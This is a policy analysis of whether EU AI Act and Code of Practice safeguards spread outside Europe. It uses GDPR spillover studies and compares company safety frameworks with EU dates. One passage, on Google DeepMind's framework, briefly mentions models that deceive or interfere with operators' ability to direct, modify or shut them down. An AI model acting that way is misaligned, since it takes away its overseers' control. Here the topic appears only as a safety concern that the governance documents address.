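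Forecasters disagreed about whether chatbot labels would spread beyond Europe. Brookings thought that most websites would tell visitors worldwide when they were talking to a chatbot, because adding a notice is trivial, but that phone apps might not, since companies already make national versions of them. Siegmann and Anderljung replied in effect that showing a notice only to Europeans is just as trivial, so they expected it to spread only where customers took it as a sign of a trustworthy product. Both options cost so little that the cost rule barely helps predict which one a company will choose. Because a company could easily leave the label out in Japan, its presence there is better evidence of voluntary extension than a worldwide security measure would be, provided that no Japanese rule or campaign explains it.

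Features and terms of service are easier to predict. Developers can switch a feature off by location, and some have withheld features from the EU. The Code requires signatories' terms to prohibit users from infringing copyright, but a company can put that clause in its European terms alone, and privacy terms proved easy to separate under the GDPR. Spillover here should be low. If it occurs, cost is unlikely to explain it, except perhaps the small cost of maintaining two sets of terms.

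A company can confine the model reports required by the Code to Europe, as it can with incident reports. A model report has to justify the company's decision that the risks are acceptable and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office treats all of this as confidential. To write the report, though, the company may still have to run new tests or put an executive in charge of risk. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that companies would often apply a new risk-management system worldwide, because much of the expense is in setting it up.

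### Motives other than cost

A company may extend a safeguard beyond Europe even when confining it to Europe would cost little. One reason, which Bradford describes, is concern for its reputation. Siegmann and Anderljung mention that Nestlé was criticized for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. They think AI companies are especially exposed to such criticism, because the press watches them closely and their employees have protested against company decisions.

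Customers can also ask for the EU version. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand see the EU's CE mark, which shows that a product meets European safety rules, as a sign of quality. A business that builds hiring software on someone else's language model may need the developer's documentation to satisfy EU law and write that requirement into the contract. Crum argues that this kind of demand matters more for AI than for earlier digital products because companies cannot create enough trust on their own and regulation supplies some of it.

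A company may also apply a safeguard worldwide for convenience. Brookings describes companies standardising a product to keep their business processes simple, and a developer might reasonably prefer one launch checklist for all its staff. Competition can make this easier or harder. If a few large companies dominate a market and all adopt the EU standard, none of them is at a disadvantage to the others. Siegmann and Anderljung cite the EU's code on online hate speech, which Google and Facebook applied worldwide, as a possible example.

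These motives affect who deserves credit for a safeguard's spread. If a developer extends a safeguard only to avoid paying for two versions, the EU rule probably deserves nearly all the credit. If the developer fears being caught giving Americans less protection than Europeans, the journalists and campaigners who would expose it deserve a share, since the safeguard might have stayed in Europe without them. A Japanese hospital that refuses to buy software without EU-style documentation also deserves some credit.

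Companies' stated motives are seldom reliable, but their behaviour across products gives some clues. A developer that cares mainly about cost should keep safeguards within Europe wherever a separate European version costs little. One worried about its reputation should extend beyond Europe the safeguards the public sees, such as labels in a well-known consumer app, and put less effort into those only business customers see. If a developer is responding to customers, its safeguards should appear first in the products and countries whose buyers asked for them.

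## What companies did outside Europe when the GDPR took effect

The GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, is the best-measured precedent for the AI Act. Among other things, it lets people see the data a company holds about them and have it corrected or deleted. Online services with users on several continents had to decide whether to treat Americans and Australians the same as Europeans. Bradford thought the de facto effect was particularly strong in data privacy. Researchers have since tested this in three large studies, and their results seem to conflict.

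### Who had to obey the GDPR

The GDPR's direct legal reach depends on where a company and its users are. It covers a company that handles personal data through an establishment in the EU, even if the user is in Brazil. It also covers a company based elsewhere that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A website's language, currency and marketing help show whether it targets people in the EU. The earlier EU law bound a foreign company only if it used equipment located in the EU.

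In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) arrange the possibilities in a four-cell table. The version below adds the changes they measured just after the GDPR took effect in how many other companies' domains a website contacted and how many of those domains set cookies.

| | Website based in the EU | Website based outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Audience in the EU | GDPR applies. Domains −7.6%, with cookies −10.4% | GDPR applies. Domains −4.5%, with cookies −7.0% |
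| Audience outside the EU | GDPR applies. Domains −4.9%, with cookies −6.5% | GDPR does not apply. Domains −2.2%, with cookies −3.1% |

In three of the cells, a company that changed its conduct may just have been obeying the GDPR. Only the bottom-right cell, where both the website and its audience are outside the EU, tests for a de facto effect.

### Tracking by websites beyond the law's reach

Most websites load some material from other companies' servers, such as adverts, videos and tools for counting visitors. Each request can pass on information about the visitor. Some of the servers also reply with a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same browser later. Peukert and colleagues counted the outside domains that 110,706 websites contacted, roughly every two weeks from May 2017 to November 2018. They then estimated how far the count jumped when the GDPR took effect. Slightly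 simplified, their model for each of the four groups is:

*log(outside domains + 1) = the website's usual level + trend + jump × (0 before 25 May 2018, 1 after)*

The trend can have a different slope before and after that date, so a gradual change does not count as a jump.

The 68,567 websites in the bottom-right cell contacted 2.2 percent fewer outside domains, and 3.1 percent fewer domains that set cookies. These estimates are precise, but the change was small. The average website in this group contacted about 15 outside domains, so a 2.2 percent decrease was about a third of one domain. This decrease was about 30 percent as large as the one at websites based in the EU with EU audiences.

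Most of this reduction did not last. The use of outside domains had been rising for years, and by mid-November the websites in the bottom-right cell were using far more of them than just before the GDPR. Their cookie use had returned to its earlier level by October, while it stayed lower in the three groups bound by the GDPR. An analyst checking cookies would have found a de facto effect in June 2018 but little or none in early October. Cookie use then fell in all four groups. Apple and Mozilla had just released browsers that blocked many tracking cookies, and this may explain the drop better than the GDPR, which had taken effect five months earlier.

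Peukert and colleagues are cautious about claiming that the GDPR caused the jump, because the law could have influenced websites anywhere, leaving them no clean control group. The same problem affects comparisons between countries. The researchers also looked for other explanations. Websites offering pirated material, which they expected to ignore the law, showed no significant change. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, which broke in March 2018, was not a good explanation, since requests to Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR than after the scandal.

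The crawler that collected the data visited every website from California. That location suits a test of spillover, but the figures for websites with European audiences don't show what Europeans saw. Peukert and colleagues checked their results against data from a browser extension with users in both places and reached the same basic conclusion. The crawler's location also suggests that the bottom-right cell may understate the de facto effect. When an American website with many European visitors contacted fewer trackers, visitors in California benefited too, although the GDPR did not protect them.

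On the other hand, some of the change in the bottom-right cell may not have been voluntary. EU regulators didn't publish their guidelines on the GDPR's territorial reach until six months after it took effect, so the owner of a website with a few European visitors may have removed trackers in case the law applied. Suppliers may also have made some of the changes. If an advertising company retired a tracking domain because of the GDPR, every website using it would have contacted one fewer domain, even if the website's owner changed nothing.

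Less popular websites made most of the cuts in suppliers. Among the world's 1,000 most visited websites, those based outside the EU showed little sign of any. Small websites cannot easily check what their suppliers do with personal data, and removing some suppliers is a simple way to reduce the risk.

### Promises in privacy policies

In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter (2022) studied what companies promised their users by tracking the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were popular American websites run from outside the EU, and the rest were German and British websites that served mostly as a comparison group.

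In the two weeks around 25 May 2018, the American policies gained almost 20 percent new text on average, far more than at any other time in the study. New text does not necessarily give anyone new rights, so coders read the April and October 2018 policies of 246 of the websites, checking for nine items that the GDPR requires, such as the right to have data deleted. For each item, they recorded whether the policy promised it to everyone, only to Europeans or to nobody.

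By October, 52 of the 150 American websites in this sample promised European users more than half of the nine required items. Only 10 of those 52, about a fifth, promised as much to American users. On average, the websites promised 2.98 items to Europeans and 1.23 to Americans. Some Americans gained a little, as 44 websites had improved their terms for American users since April, while 10 had made them worse.

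Frankenreiter also examined why some of the 70 American websites that had strengthened their policies gave everyone the same terms. If they wanted to avoid the cost of treating users differently, websites with a large share of European users should have been more likely to extend the terms to everyone, because they had relatively less to gain from separate terms. Small websites should also have been more likely to do so, because a system for keeping users' data apart has fixed costs that a large company can absorb more easily.

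The share of European users made no clear difference to whether a website extended the terms to users outside Europe, but larger websites were more likely to do so. For an online shop with a tenth of its users in Europe, the estimated probability was about 24 percent with 22 million monthly visitors and 40 percent with 113 million. For a dating or adult website with 22 million, it was 81 percent. Dating and adult websites probably find it no harder than other websites to tell European users from others, but their users have good reason to care about privacy. Frankenreiter concludes that customer demand probably mattered more than cost, and suggests that the largest companies may also have hoped to convince American regulators that new rules were unnecessary.

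This is reasonable evidence against cost as the main motive for extending privacy terms, though 70 websites is a small sample and nobody measured their costs directly. It is weaker evidence about other safeguards, because a right in a privacy policy is one of the easiest things to confine to Europe. Under the cost rule, few companies should extend such a right merely to avoid running two versions. Frankenreiter accepts that companies would find it harder to confine changes to a website's structure or design.

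By contrast, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, hand-coded the privacy policies on the US-facing and EU-facing websites of 177 firms and found that 75 percent used the same policy for both. They consider the results consistent with cost driving firms' choices. In *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview, Marotta-Wurgler adds that firms were more likely to extend the terms that were cheaper to honour.

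A physical presence in the EU was the strongest predictor of spillover. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis suggest that compliance staff carry norms and expertise across borders, so a firm's American lawyers take the GDPR seriously when their European colleagues do. This is plausible, but an establishment in the EU also widens the GDPR's direct legal reach. Some of these firms may have been unsure whether the law already covered their dealings with Americans.

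### Why the results differ

The 75 percent figure counts firms with a shared policy, while Frankenreiter's much lower figure counts websites that promised Americans most of what the GDPR requires. A company can use one policy everywhere and promise very little in it. In Frankenreiter's sample, 92 of the 150 American websites did not favour Europeans, which at 61 percent is not very far from 75. But at least 82 of those 92 did not promise anyone even half of the nine items.

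A single privacy policy can also give users different rights depending on where they live. Pinterest's American policy of 2018 listed the rights to see, correct and delete personal data under the words "If you're an EEA user" (the European Economic Area is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Under Airbnb's policy of April 2018, all users could ask the company to erase their data, but in January 2019 Airbnb limited full deletion to "certain jurisdictions". An analyst whose data ended in 2018 would have counted Airbnb as a lasting example of the Brussels effect.

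Regional sections can mislead in the opposite direction too. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (Brackin, 2026) examined the policies of 123 large companies and found 77 that seemed to describe some practice clearly only in a section for a particular region, such as California or the EU, even though the practice, such as selling data to advertisers, might affect users everywhere. A stricter count found 54. The companies were not chosen at random, so these proportions may not hold for companies in general. But the results show why an analyst has to read the regional sections as well as the main text, since a European section may contain either a right that only Europeans have or the only clear account of something the company does to everyone.

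Differences in the samples probably also explain some of the gap. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis studied firms with both US-facing and EU-facing websites, while Frankenreiter started from the most popular websites in the United States, some of which had few European users. The firms in Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's sample had more EU exposure on average, and more reason to know what the GDPR required.

Peukert and colleagues measured what websites did, which may be why they found change among websites that EU law did not cover. They point out that writing a separate privacy policy for each territory is easier and cheaper than building a separate website. That was a good explanation for 2018, but newer measurements suggest that websites now separate visitors by territory quite easily.

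*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compares tracking and cookie banners on the same 525 globally popular websites when visited from different countries. Visitors from EU countries triggered 50.5 percent fewer connections to trackers than visitors from elsewhere. Websites averaged 4.2 such connections in Germany and 11.7 in California. According to *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*, Help Net Security's article on the study, 28 percent of the websites showed a cookie banner in all ten countries tested, and about as many showed none anywhere. The rest showed one only in some countries, usually just Germany and Spain. The study therefore describes EU law as mainly a "Brussels shield", which protects Europeans but does little for others.

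Much of that protection depends on a cookie banner that a website can show or hide depending on the visitor's location. In *RegTrack* (2026), a visitor in France encountered on average 9.3 advertising and tracking domains before accepting cookies and 33.9 afterwards. Companies such as OneTrust now supply the consent tools for a large share of websites, which has probably made it cheaper to treat visitors differently by location.

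The 50.5 percent figure is also an imperfect measure of the GDPR's effect in Europe. If the websites that show a banner everywhere also track Californians less because of EU law, the gap between Germany and California understates the law's effect. Tracking could also differ between countries for other reasons, such as how much advertisers will pay to reach people in each one.

### What Facebook, Google and Microsoft promised in 2018

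The belief that the GDPR had spread worldwide came largely from a few prominent announcements. On 17 April 2018, Facebook promised new privacy protections to everyone, "No Matter Where You Live". Google announced changes in May. Frankenreiter found that both companies rewrote more than three-quarters of their privacy policies and showed essentially the same version to Americans and Europeans. Only 18 percent of the American websites studied changed their policies as much.

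Facebook did not entirely keep its promise to use facial recognition only for people who turned the feature on. Europeans did have to turn it on, but the US government later alleged that for many Americans it was on automatically. The allegation was part of a case that Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, for $5 billion in 2019. A company that voluntarily extends a safeguard can therefore face penalties at home for breaking its word, so the local regulator deserves some of the credit if the safeguard lasts.

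Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook also switched the provider of its service to users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to one of its American companies. Under the GDPR, an EU-based company owes the same duties to users outside the EU as to those inside. The switch therefore moved these users from a cell of the four-cell table where the GDPR applied to the one where it did not. Facebook could still give them the protections it had promised, but they would have more difficulty enforcing them under EU law. Frankenreiter notes that some commentators saw this as the main reason for the change.

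WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, was more open about treating its markets differently. In April 2018 it posted a new policy on its German website explaining users' rights under the GDPR, but its American policy stayed the same from August 2016 to January 2020. A parent company's announcement is therefore weak evidence of what each of its products does. Amazon also changed the policy on its European websites three days before the GDPR took effect, but didn't change the American one.

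Microsoft said in May 2018 that it would apply the GDPR to all consumers worldwide, according to Peukert and colleagues. They list Microsoft among the global companies that saved money by offering one version of their products. The statement is good evidence of a commitment, but confirming that Microsoft kept it would require sending the same deletion request from Ohio and from Austria and comparing the replies.

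Still, these announcements matter more than a count of companies suggests. Frankenreiter acknowledges that four of the five biggest online services chose to comply globally. Those four may reach a large share of American internet users, so the Brussels effect can look considerably stronger when an analyst counts people instead of websites.

### What carries over to AI models

The GDPR gives rights to individuals, and a company can check where someone lives before answering a request. GPAI duties apply mostly to the model, so the evidence on privacy policies probably understates how far evaluations, security measures and limits on training data will spread outside Europe.

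The GDPR evidence is a better guide to the parts of an AI product that a developer can vary by user, such as terms of service, complaints procedures and controls over personal data. Frankenreiter's figure of about a fifth is a rough starting point for how often companies extend such terms to users outside Europe, but it comes from websites in 2018 and could be far off for AI developers. Labels and content filters look more like cookie banners, which some companies show everywhere and others only where the law requires them.

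The timing of changes will be weaker evidence of EU influence for AI than it was for the GDPR. Few, if any, American websites had policies that met many of the GDPR's requirements before April 2018, so a sudden change that May pointed fairly clearly to EU law. AI developers were publishing safety frameworks before the AI Act existed, and their EU duties have arrived in stages. Small samples will also make effects harder to detect. Peukert and colleagues could detect a change of 2 percent because they had tens of thousands of websites outside the law's reach. A study of frontier AI has perhaps a dozen developers, so one company's unusual decision can change the result.

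The largest websites were the most likely to extend privacy rights to users outside Europe but did the least to cut trackers, perhaps because promising a right to delete data cost them little compared with losing advertising revenue. Large AI developers might similarly extend documents and user rights beyond Europe, but not safeguards that slow down their products.

Enforcement is another difference. European regulators have issued 833 fines, totalling €3.01 billion, for handling data without a proper legal basis, according to Help Net Security. In countries with consent rules similar to the GDPR's but less enforcement, such as Brazil and South Africa, tracking was much closer to Californian levels than to German ones. A weak response to the AI Act before the first fines may therefore be poor evidence of whether companies can separate their markets.

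The methods used to study the GDPR apply to AI safeguards better than the numbers do. An analyst can start with developers that have adopted a safeguard in the EU and count how many also apply it elsewhere, which leaves out developers that have not adopted it anywhere. Checking again after six months or a year would catch reversals like Airbnb's. The finding about physical presence also suggests a test. If compliance staff spread EU norms inside a company, developers with European offices should apply more of the Code of Practice to models they do not sell in the EU than developers without them do.

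## Checking whether safety frameworks and company policies follow EU rules

Safety frameworks are harder to attribute to EU law than the privacy policies of 2018, because the first developers to write such frameworks did so before the EU had settled any rules for general-purpose models. When an American framework resembles the EU's Code of Practice, the company may have followed the Code, the Code's drafters may have followed the company, or both may have drawn on the same summits and research.

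### Company frameworks beside EU dates

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyzes a later version of Anthropic's framework.

| Date | Company documents and summits | EU rules on models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The European Parliament has voted for duties on model developers, but there is no agreed text |
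| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Negotiators reached a political deal about ten days earlier |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework; the Seoul commitments | The Act is almost law, but work on the Code has not begun |
| February 2025 | Frameworks from Microsoft and Meta, and a draft from xAI | Two drafts of the Code are public |
| August and September 2025 | xAI's finished framework; Google DeepMind's third version | The final Code is out and duties apply to new models |
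| February 2026 | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy | Duties apply, but the Commission cannot yet fine anyone |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The power to fine is less than three months away |

The cluster of frameworks in February 2025 has a simple explanation outside EU law. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris that month. The UK government first published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, and more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 companies, up from the original 16.

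### Were the first companies anticipating EU law?

Companies that made voluntary promises in autumn 2023 knew that Brussels meant to legislate. *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders* (2025) traces the EU AI Act back to a European Commission White Paper of February 2020, and by June 2023 the European Parliament wanted developers of large models to assess and reduce risks. In October 2023, when the G7 countries were about to agree a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, Foo reported in *G7 to agree AI code of conduct for companies* that Vera Jourova, the Commission's digital chief, saw the code as a bridge until regulation was in place.

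But the contents of the early frameworks fit this explanation badly. Anthropic's first policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The EU proposals of 2023 contained nothing like that. The idea reached the EU's rules fourteen months after Anthropic's policy, in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which asked signatories to sort dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity. The drafters had not yet decided what the tiers should be, and they asked readers whether there was "already a nascent standard or a consensus forming". Anthropic could hardly have been preparing in 2023 for a requirement that was still undecided in late 2024.

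OpenAI's framework came out ten days after the EU's political deal, which is very little time to write one. It is more plausible that Microsoft, Meta and xAI were anticipating EU rules when they published their frameworks in February 2025, since by then they could read roughly what the EU would expect. But all three had also signed the Seoul commitments, and Meta's conduct suggests that those mattered more, because it published its framework on time but refused to sign the Code five months later. The EU drafts may still have influenced the content of the frameworks, but publication dates alone cannot show this.

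Companies can also act before a law is passed in order to shape it. Anthropic published its proposal for a transparency law while US states were debating their own bills, and addressed its recommendations to legislators at "the federal, state, or international level". A developer that publishes a framework hoping that legislators will copy it is reacting to the prospect of regulation in several jurisdictions, not just the EU.

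### How company practice entered the Code

The Code's drafts list their sources. The first draft, from November 2024, names the literature on AI governance, international approaches, earlier EU codes and the expertise of the working groups. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds "industry best practice" and the experience of providers. Providers had many opportunities to contribute both. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions a workshop for them on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The European Commission says the chairs considered feedback from further provider workshops, along with 354 written submissions, before finishing the second draft.

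Company practice also influenced which risks the Code covers. One criterion in the second draft was whether providers, scientists or others had already shown that aspects of a risk could be assessed. Under the same draft, signatories were to take other companies' public frameworks into account when improving their own.

The final text builds this into its definitions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, "best practice" means what providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signatories will often have to go further and adopt the "state of the art". A recital adds that a provider's more efficient method merits "consideration for wider adoption" if it achieves equal or better safety.

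The Code can therefore keep absorbing company practice without anyone amending it. Suppose one American developer invents a better test for biological risks, and its competitors come to accept it as the best available. A signatory that ignores the test may then have trouble defending its own methods to the AI Office. If it adopts the test, it does so partly because of EU law, even though a competitor invented the test.

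People close to the drafting describe the frameworks similarly. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that the Code's "safety and security frameworks" are what companies call responsible scaling policies or preparedness frameworks, and that its model reports are basically system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. GovAI calls company frameworks a foundation for the EU AI Act and two American state laws, though this is more accurate for the Code than for the Act, which never mentions safety frameworks. GovAI had an inside view of the Code's drafting through its researcher Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of one of the working groups, who also co-wrote the 2022 forecast of a Brussels effect in AI.

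Still, the drafters added to what they copied. CSET judged that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices", and CSIS reported industry complaints that the requirement for outside evaluations went beyond the Act itself. A drafter can take the idea of a framework from Anthropic and add duties Anthropic had never accepted, such as sending a regulator a report on each new model.

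EU rules that copy an existing practice can still affect what companies do. A company is free to abandon a voluntary policy. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, GovAI concluded that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. A signatory that wants to weaken a practice covered by the Code has to consider the AI Office as well as its reputation. So the EU might have helped a safeguard survive in 2026 even if it played no part in the safeguard's adoption in 2023. The EU could also have caused companies without a framework to adopt one, even though it based its rules on the frameworks of other companies.

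### Summits, shared research and shared people

CSIS attributes the convergence mainly to "coevolution", in which companies, researchers, campaigners and governments developed the same ideas together between late 2023 and 2025, rather than to influence in either direction. It says the convergence probably does not come from a Brussels effect, and that the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order's computing threshold remains a reference point for most of the state bills, and EU negotiators used it as a benchmark.

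There is good evidence of common sources. The Code's drafters checked whether major international documents recognised a risk when deciding whether to include it in the second draft. These documents included the G7 code, an international scientific report on AI safety, and work by the UN and the OECD. The same scientist, Yoshua Bengio, was also involved in several jurisdictions. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* records that countries at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in the UK in November 2023, backed Bengio to lead that scientific report. He then supported SB 1047, a Californian bill that failed, and later chaired the Code's working group on technical safeguards.

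The Seoul commitments called for companies to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable". Six months later, the Code's first draft called for a tier at which risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", and the second draft replaced "intolerable" with "unacceptable". The word "intolerable" in a company framework may therefore come from the Seoul commitments, and so may its use in the EU draft.

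The fact that some of the same people worked on policy in different jurisdictions is weaker evidence against EU influence than CSIS suggests, because they can carry ideas in either direction. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the Code and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned. He could have brought ideas from Brussels to California. The CSIS account makes a purely European origin very unlikely, but it cannot show how much each jurisdiction contributed.

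### Features that point to the Code

Much of the content has several possible sources, so a general resemblance between a framework and the Code proves little. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison in which University of Oxford researchers found a great deal of alignment between the Code's safety measures and companies' public frameworks. We would expect this under all three explanations. The features useful as evidence are those that appear in the Code and hardly anywhere else.

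*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition by one of the vice-chairs, lists the four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Every US bill in the CSIS comparison covers the first two, and most now cover the third. None covers large-scale manipulation, so that risk is the best of the four for detecting EU influence.

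| Feature of a company framework | Other places it could have come from | Value as a sign of EU influence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Company frameworks from 2023; all the US bills | Very low |
| The term "systemic risk" | The G7 code of October 2023 | Low |
| Version numbers and dated changes | Anthropic's earlier practice | Low |
| Incident reports within 15 days | Several US state laws and bills | Low |
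| Harmful manipulation as a tested risk | OpenAI's 2023 framework, which covered persuasion | Fairly high |
| Separate incident deadlines of two, five and ten days | No US bill in the comparison | High |
| Exemptions for "similarly safe or safer" models | No obvious source outside the Code | Very high |

The term "systemic risk" in a company's policy is weaker evidence of EU influence than its frequency in EU documents might suggest. The G7 (2023) had already asked companies to address "systemic risks" almost two years before the final Code.

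Even a strong match shows only that the company wrote its text with the Code in mind. It could have renamed something it was already doing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that any developer may copy, draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on existing company policies. A developer that used the template would match the Code's language whether or not it changed its tests.

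### Framework versions before and after July 2025

Google DeepMind made the most telling changes. Its first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biological risks, cyberattacks and AI research. The third version, published about ten weeks after the Code, added harmful manipulation. It also expanded an exploratory section on deceptive models to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The two additions match two of the Code's four risks, one in nearly the same words, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

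They do not establish who influenced whom, though. Google DeepMind says that the new section on manipulation builds on its own research. Drafts of the Code had been public for ten months, and providers attended the drafting workshops, so a company could have suggested wording that it later adopted from the Code. The EU most likely contributed by making manipulation a priority for a company that had left it out of its first framework. Google DeepMind's framework applies to its frontier models generally, not just in Europe, so any resulting tests would also have benefited users elsewhere.

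OpenAI's history is nearly the reverse. Its 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of four risks, well before the EU had a list. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, while drafts of the Code still listed manipulation, and agreed to sign the Code three months later. An analyst should check whether OpenAI has since resumed manipulation tests that it had decided to stop. If it has, the Code would be a much better explanation than the company's own judgement.

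The parts of OpenAI's 2026 framework borrowed from the EU, such as reviewing its model reports every six months, mostly concern paperwork. The framework also serves as the one that California requires, so it is not an annex written only for Europe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows fewer signs of the Code's influence. Before July 2025, it provided for an officer in charge of the policy, a way for staff to report possible breaches anonymously, and the release of key materials about evaluations. The Code encourages similar arrangements, but it cannot have been Anthropic's original reason for adopting them.

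Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a new structure built around a safety roadmap and regular "Risk Reports", and none of its headings use the Code's terms. Its section on external review resembles the Code's requirement for independent evaluators, but Anthropic's reviewers examine the company's reports, whereas the Code requires outsiders to test the model. In April 2026 Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, request such reviews and approve the reviewers, which the Code does not call for. Anthropic put its response to California's SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so its main policy may be a poor place to look for the influence of any law.

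When a company revises its policy often, the date of a new version is almost useless for telling whether the company was responding to EU rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine. But Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in 134 days, or about one new version every five weeks, so almost any EU date in that period would have had a new version close to it.

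xAI released a draft framework in February 2025 and the finished version in August, about three weeks after it agreed to sign the safety chapter and less than three weeks after the EU duties began. By then the Seoul deadline was six months old, so EU law is a better explanation for the timing of the final version. Campaigners are a serious rival explanation. CSIS mentions a public tracker that grades companies on their Seoul promises, and xAI had already missed its own date for finishing the document.

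Microsoft's February 2025 framework tracks weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and Meta's framework from the same month focuses on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Neither includes manipulation, so both are good baselines. If Microsoft later added manipulation and Meta did not, the Code would be the most likely reason, because Microsoft signed it and Meta refused. If both added it, the cause could be the Act, which binds them equally, or something outside the EU.

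For this reason Meta is only a partial comparison. It may also follow parts of the Code because the AI Office already accepts them, and it has changed its models and its strategy for many reasons unrelated to Europe. Few other companies could serve as the comparison instead, because the Code's chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

### What companies said about signing

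Six large American developers announced decisions or intentions within about three weeks of the Code's publication. Their statements show how they wanted others to see the Code, and a few give some idea of how much it required of them.

OpenAI was among the first companies to commit to signing the EU's code of practice for AI models. MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act's code of practice for AI models* (2025) notes that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had both committed before Anthropic did. On 21 July, Anthropic announced that it intended to sign and said that the Code advances "values that have long been championed by Anthropic". PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025) reports that Microsoft indicated only that it was likely to sign.

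Google agreed on 30 July to sign the Code but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI followed a day later. It acknowledged that a portion of the Act and the Code "promotes AI safety", but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". Meta had already refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and complained of legal uncertainties and measures that went beyond the Act.

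All these companies had something to gain from what they said. A developer that says the Code continues its own values takes credit for the rules and reassures investors that compliance will be cheap, while one that calls it a burden may be asking for weaker enforcement. Anthropic's statement supports the reverse explanation only for the parts of the Code that the company had already adopted.

The companies' actions are slightly more informative. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that it found those requirements tolerable or close to what it already planned. Meta's and xAI's objections also count against the idea that the whole Code merely described existing industry practice.

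### Company policies that cite the AI Act

Outside the small group of frontier developers, the most quoted evidence is the Thomson Reuters Foundation's analysis of corporate disclosures. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo*, gives the detailed figures. Of 2,973 companies, 13 percent had a formal AI governance framework, a much broader category than a safety framework. Of those, 53 percent cited the AI Act, and 47 percent of the companies citing it were based outside the EU. The number of non-EU companies is therefore:

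*2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96*

This group is about 3 percent of the sample. Because the published percentages are rounded, it could include between about 91 and 102 companies. American companies made up 35 percent of the group, or about 34 firms, and just over half of those were in information technology. The Foundation concluded that the effect "is not yet broad-based" but is visible where companies have the strongest market incentives to align.

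The 47 percent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the whole sample is based outside the EU. If that share were 80 percent, about 4 percent of non-EU companies would cite the Act, compared with about 18 percent of EU companies, and citing it would be mainly a European practice.

Hajdari first writes that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later explains that it applies to any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU. The later passage is more reliable, because many of the American firms in the group had a significant EU market presence, and about a quarter of the group came from European countries outside the EU, such as the UK and Switzerland, which trade heavily with it. Some of the 96 may have no legal reason to mention the Act, but finding out how many would require checking where each one sells or uses its AI.

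The article reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI "voluntarily aligned" with parts of the Code to keep access to the European market, but the Act would bind them even without the Code.

A company can cite a law without changing what it does. It may be warning investors about a legal risk, listing every rule its lawyers are watching, or describing controls it had before the Act. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* says the underlying data come from public disclosures and companies' survey answers, neither of which lets an outsider observe how a company uses AI. The main publication from the same project, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), likewise begins its findings with companies' public commitments.

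Non-EU companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on having an AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. The Act may have improved them, but the difference could also arise because large, well-staffed companies write fuller disclosures and are more likely to mention foreign laws. EU companies did better on staff training, with 49.4 percent offering it compared with 40.6 percent of the non-EU group.

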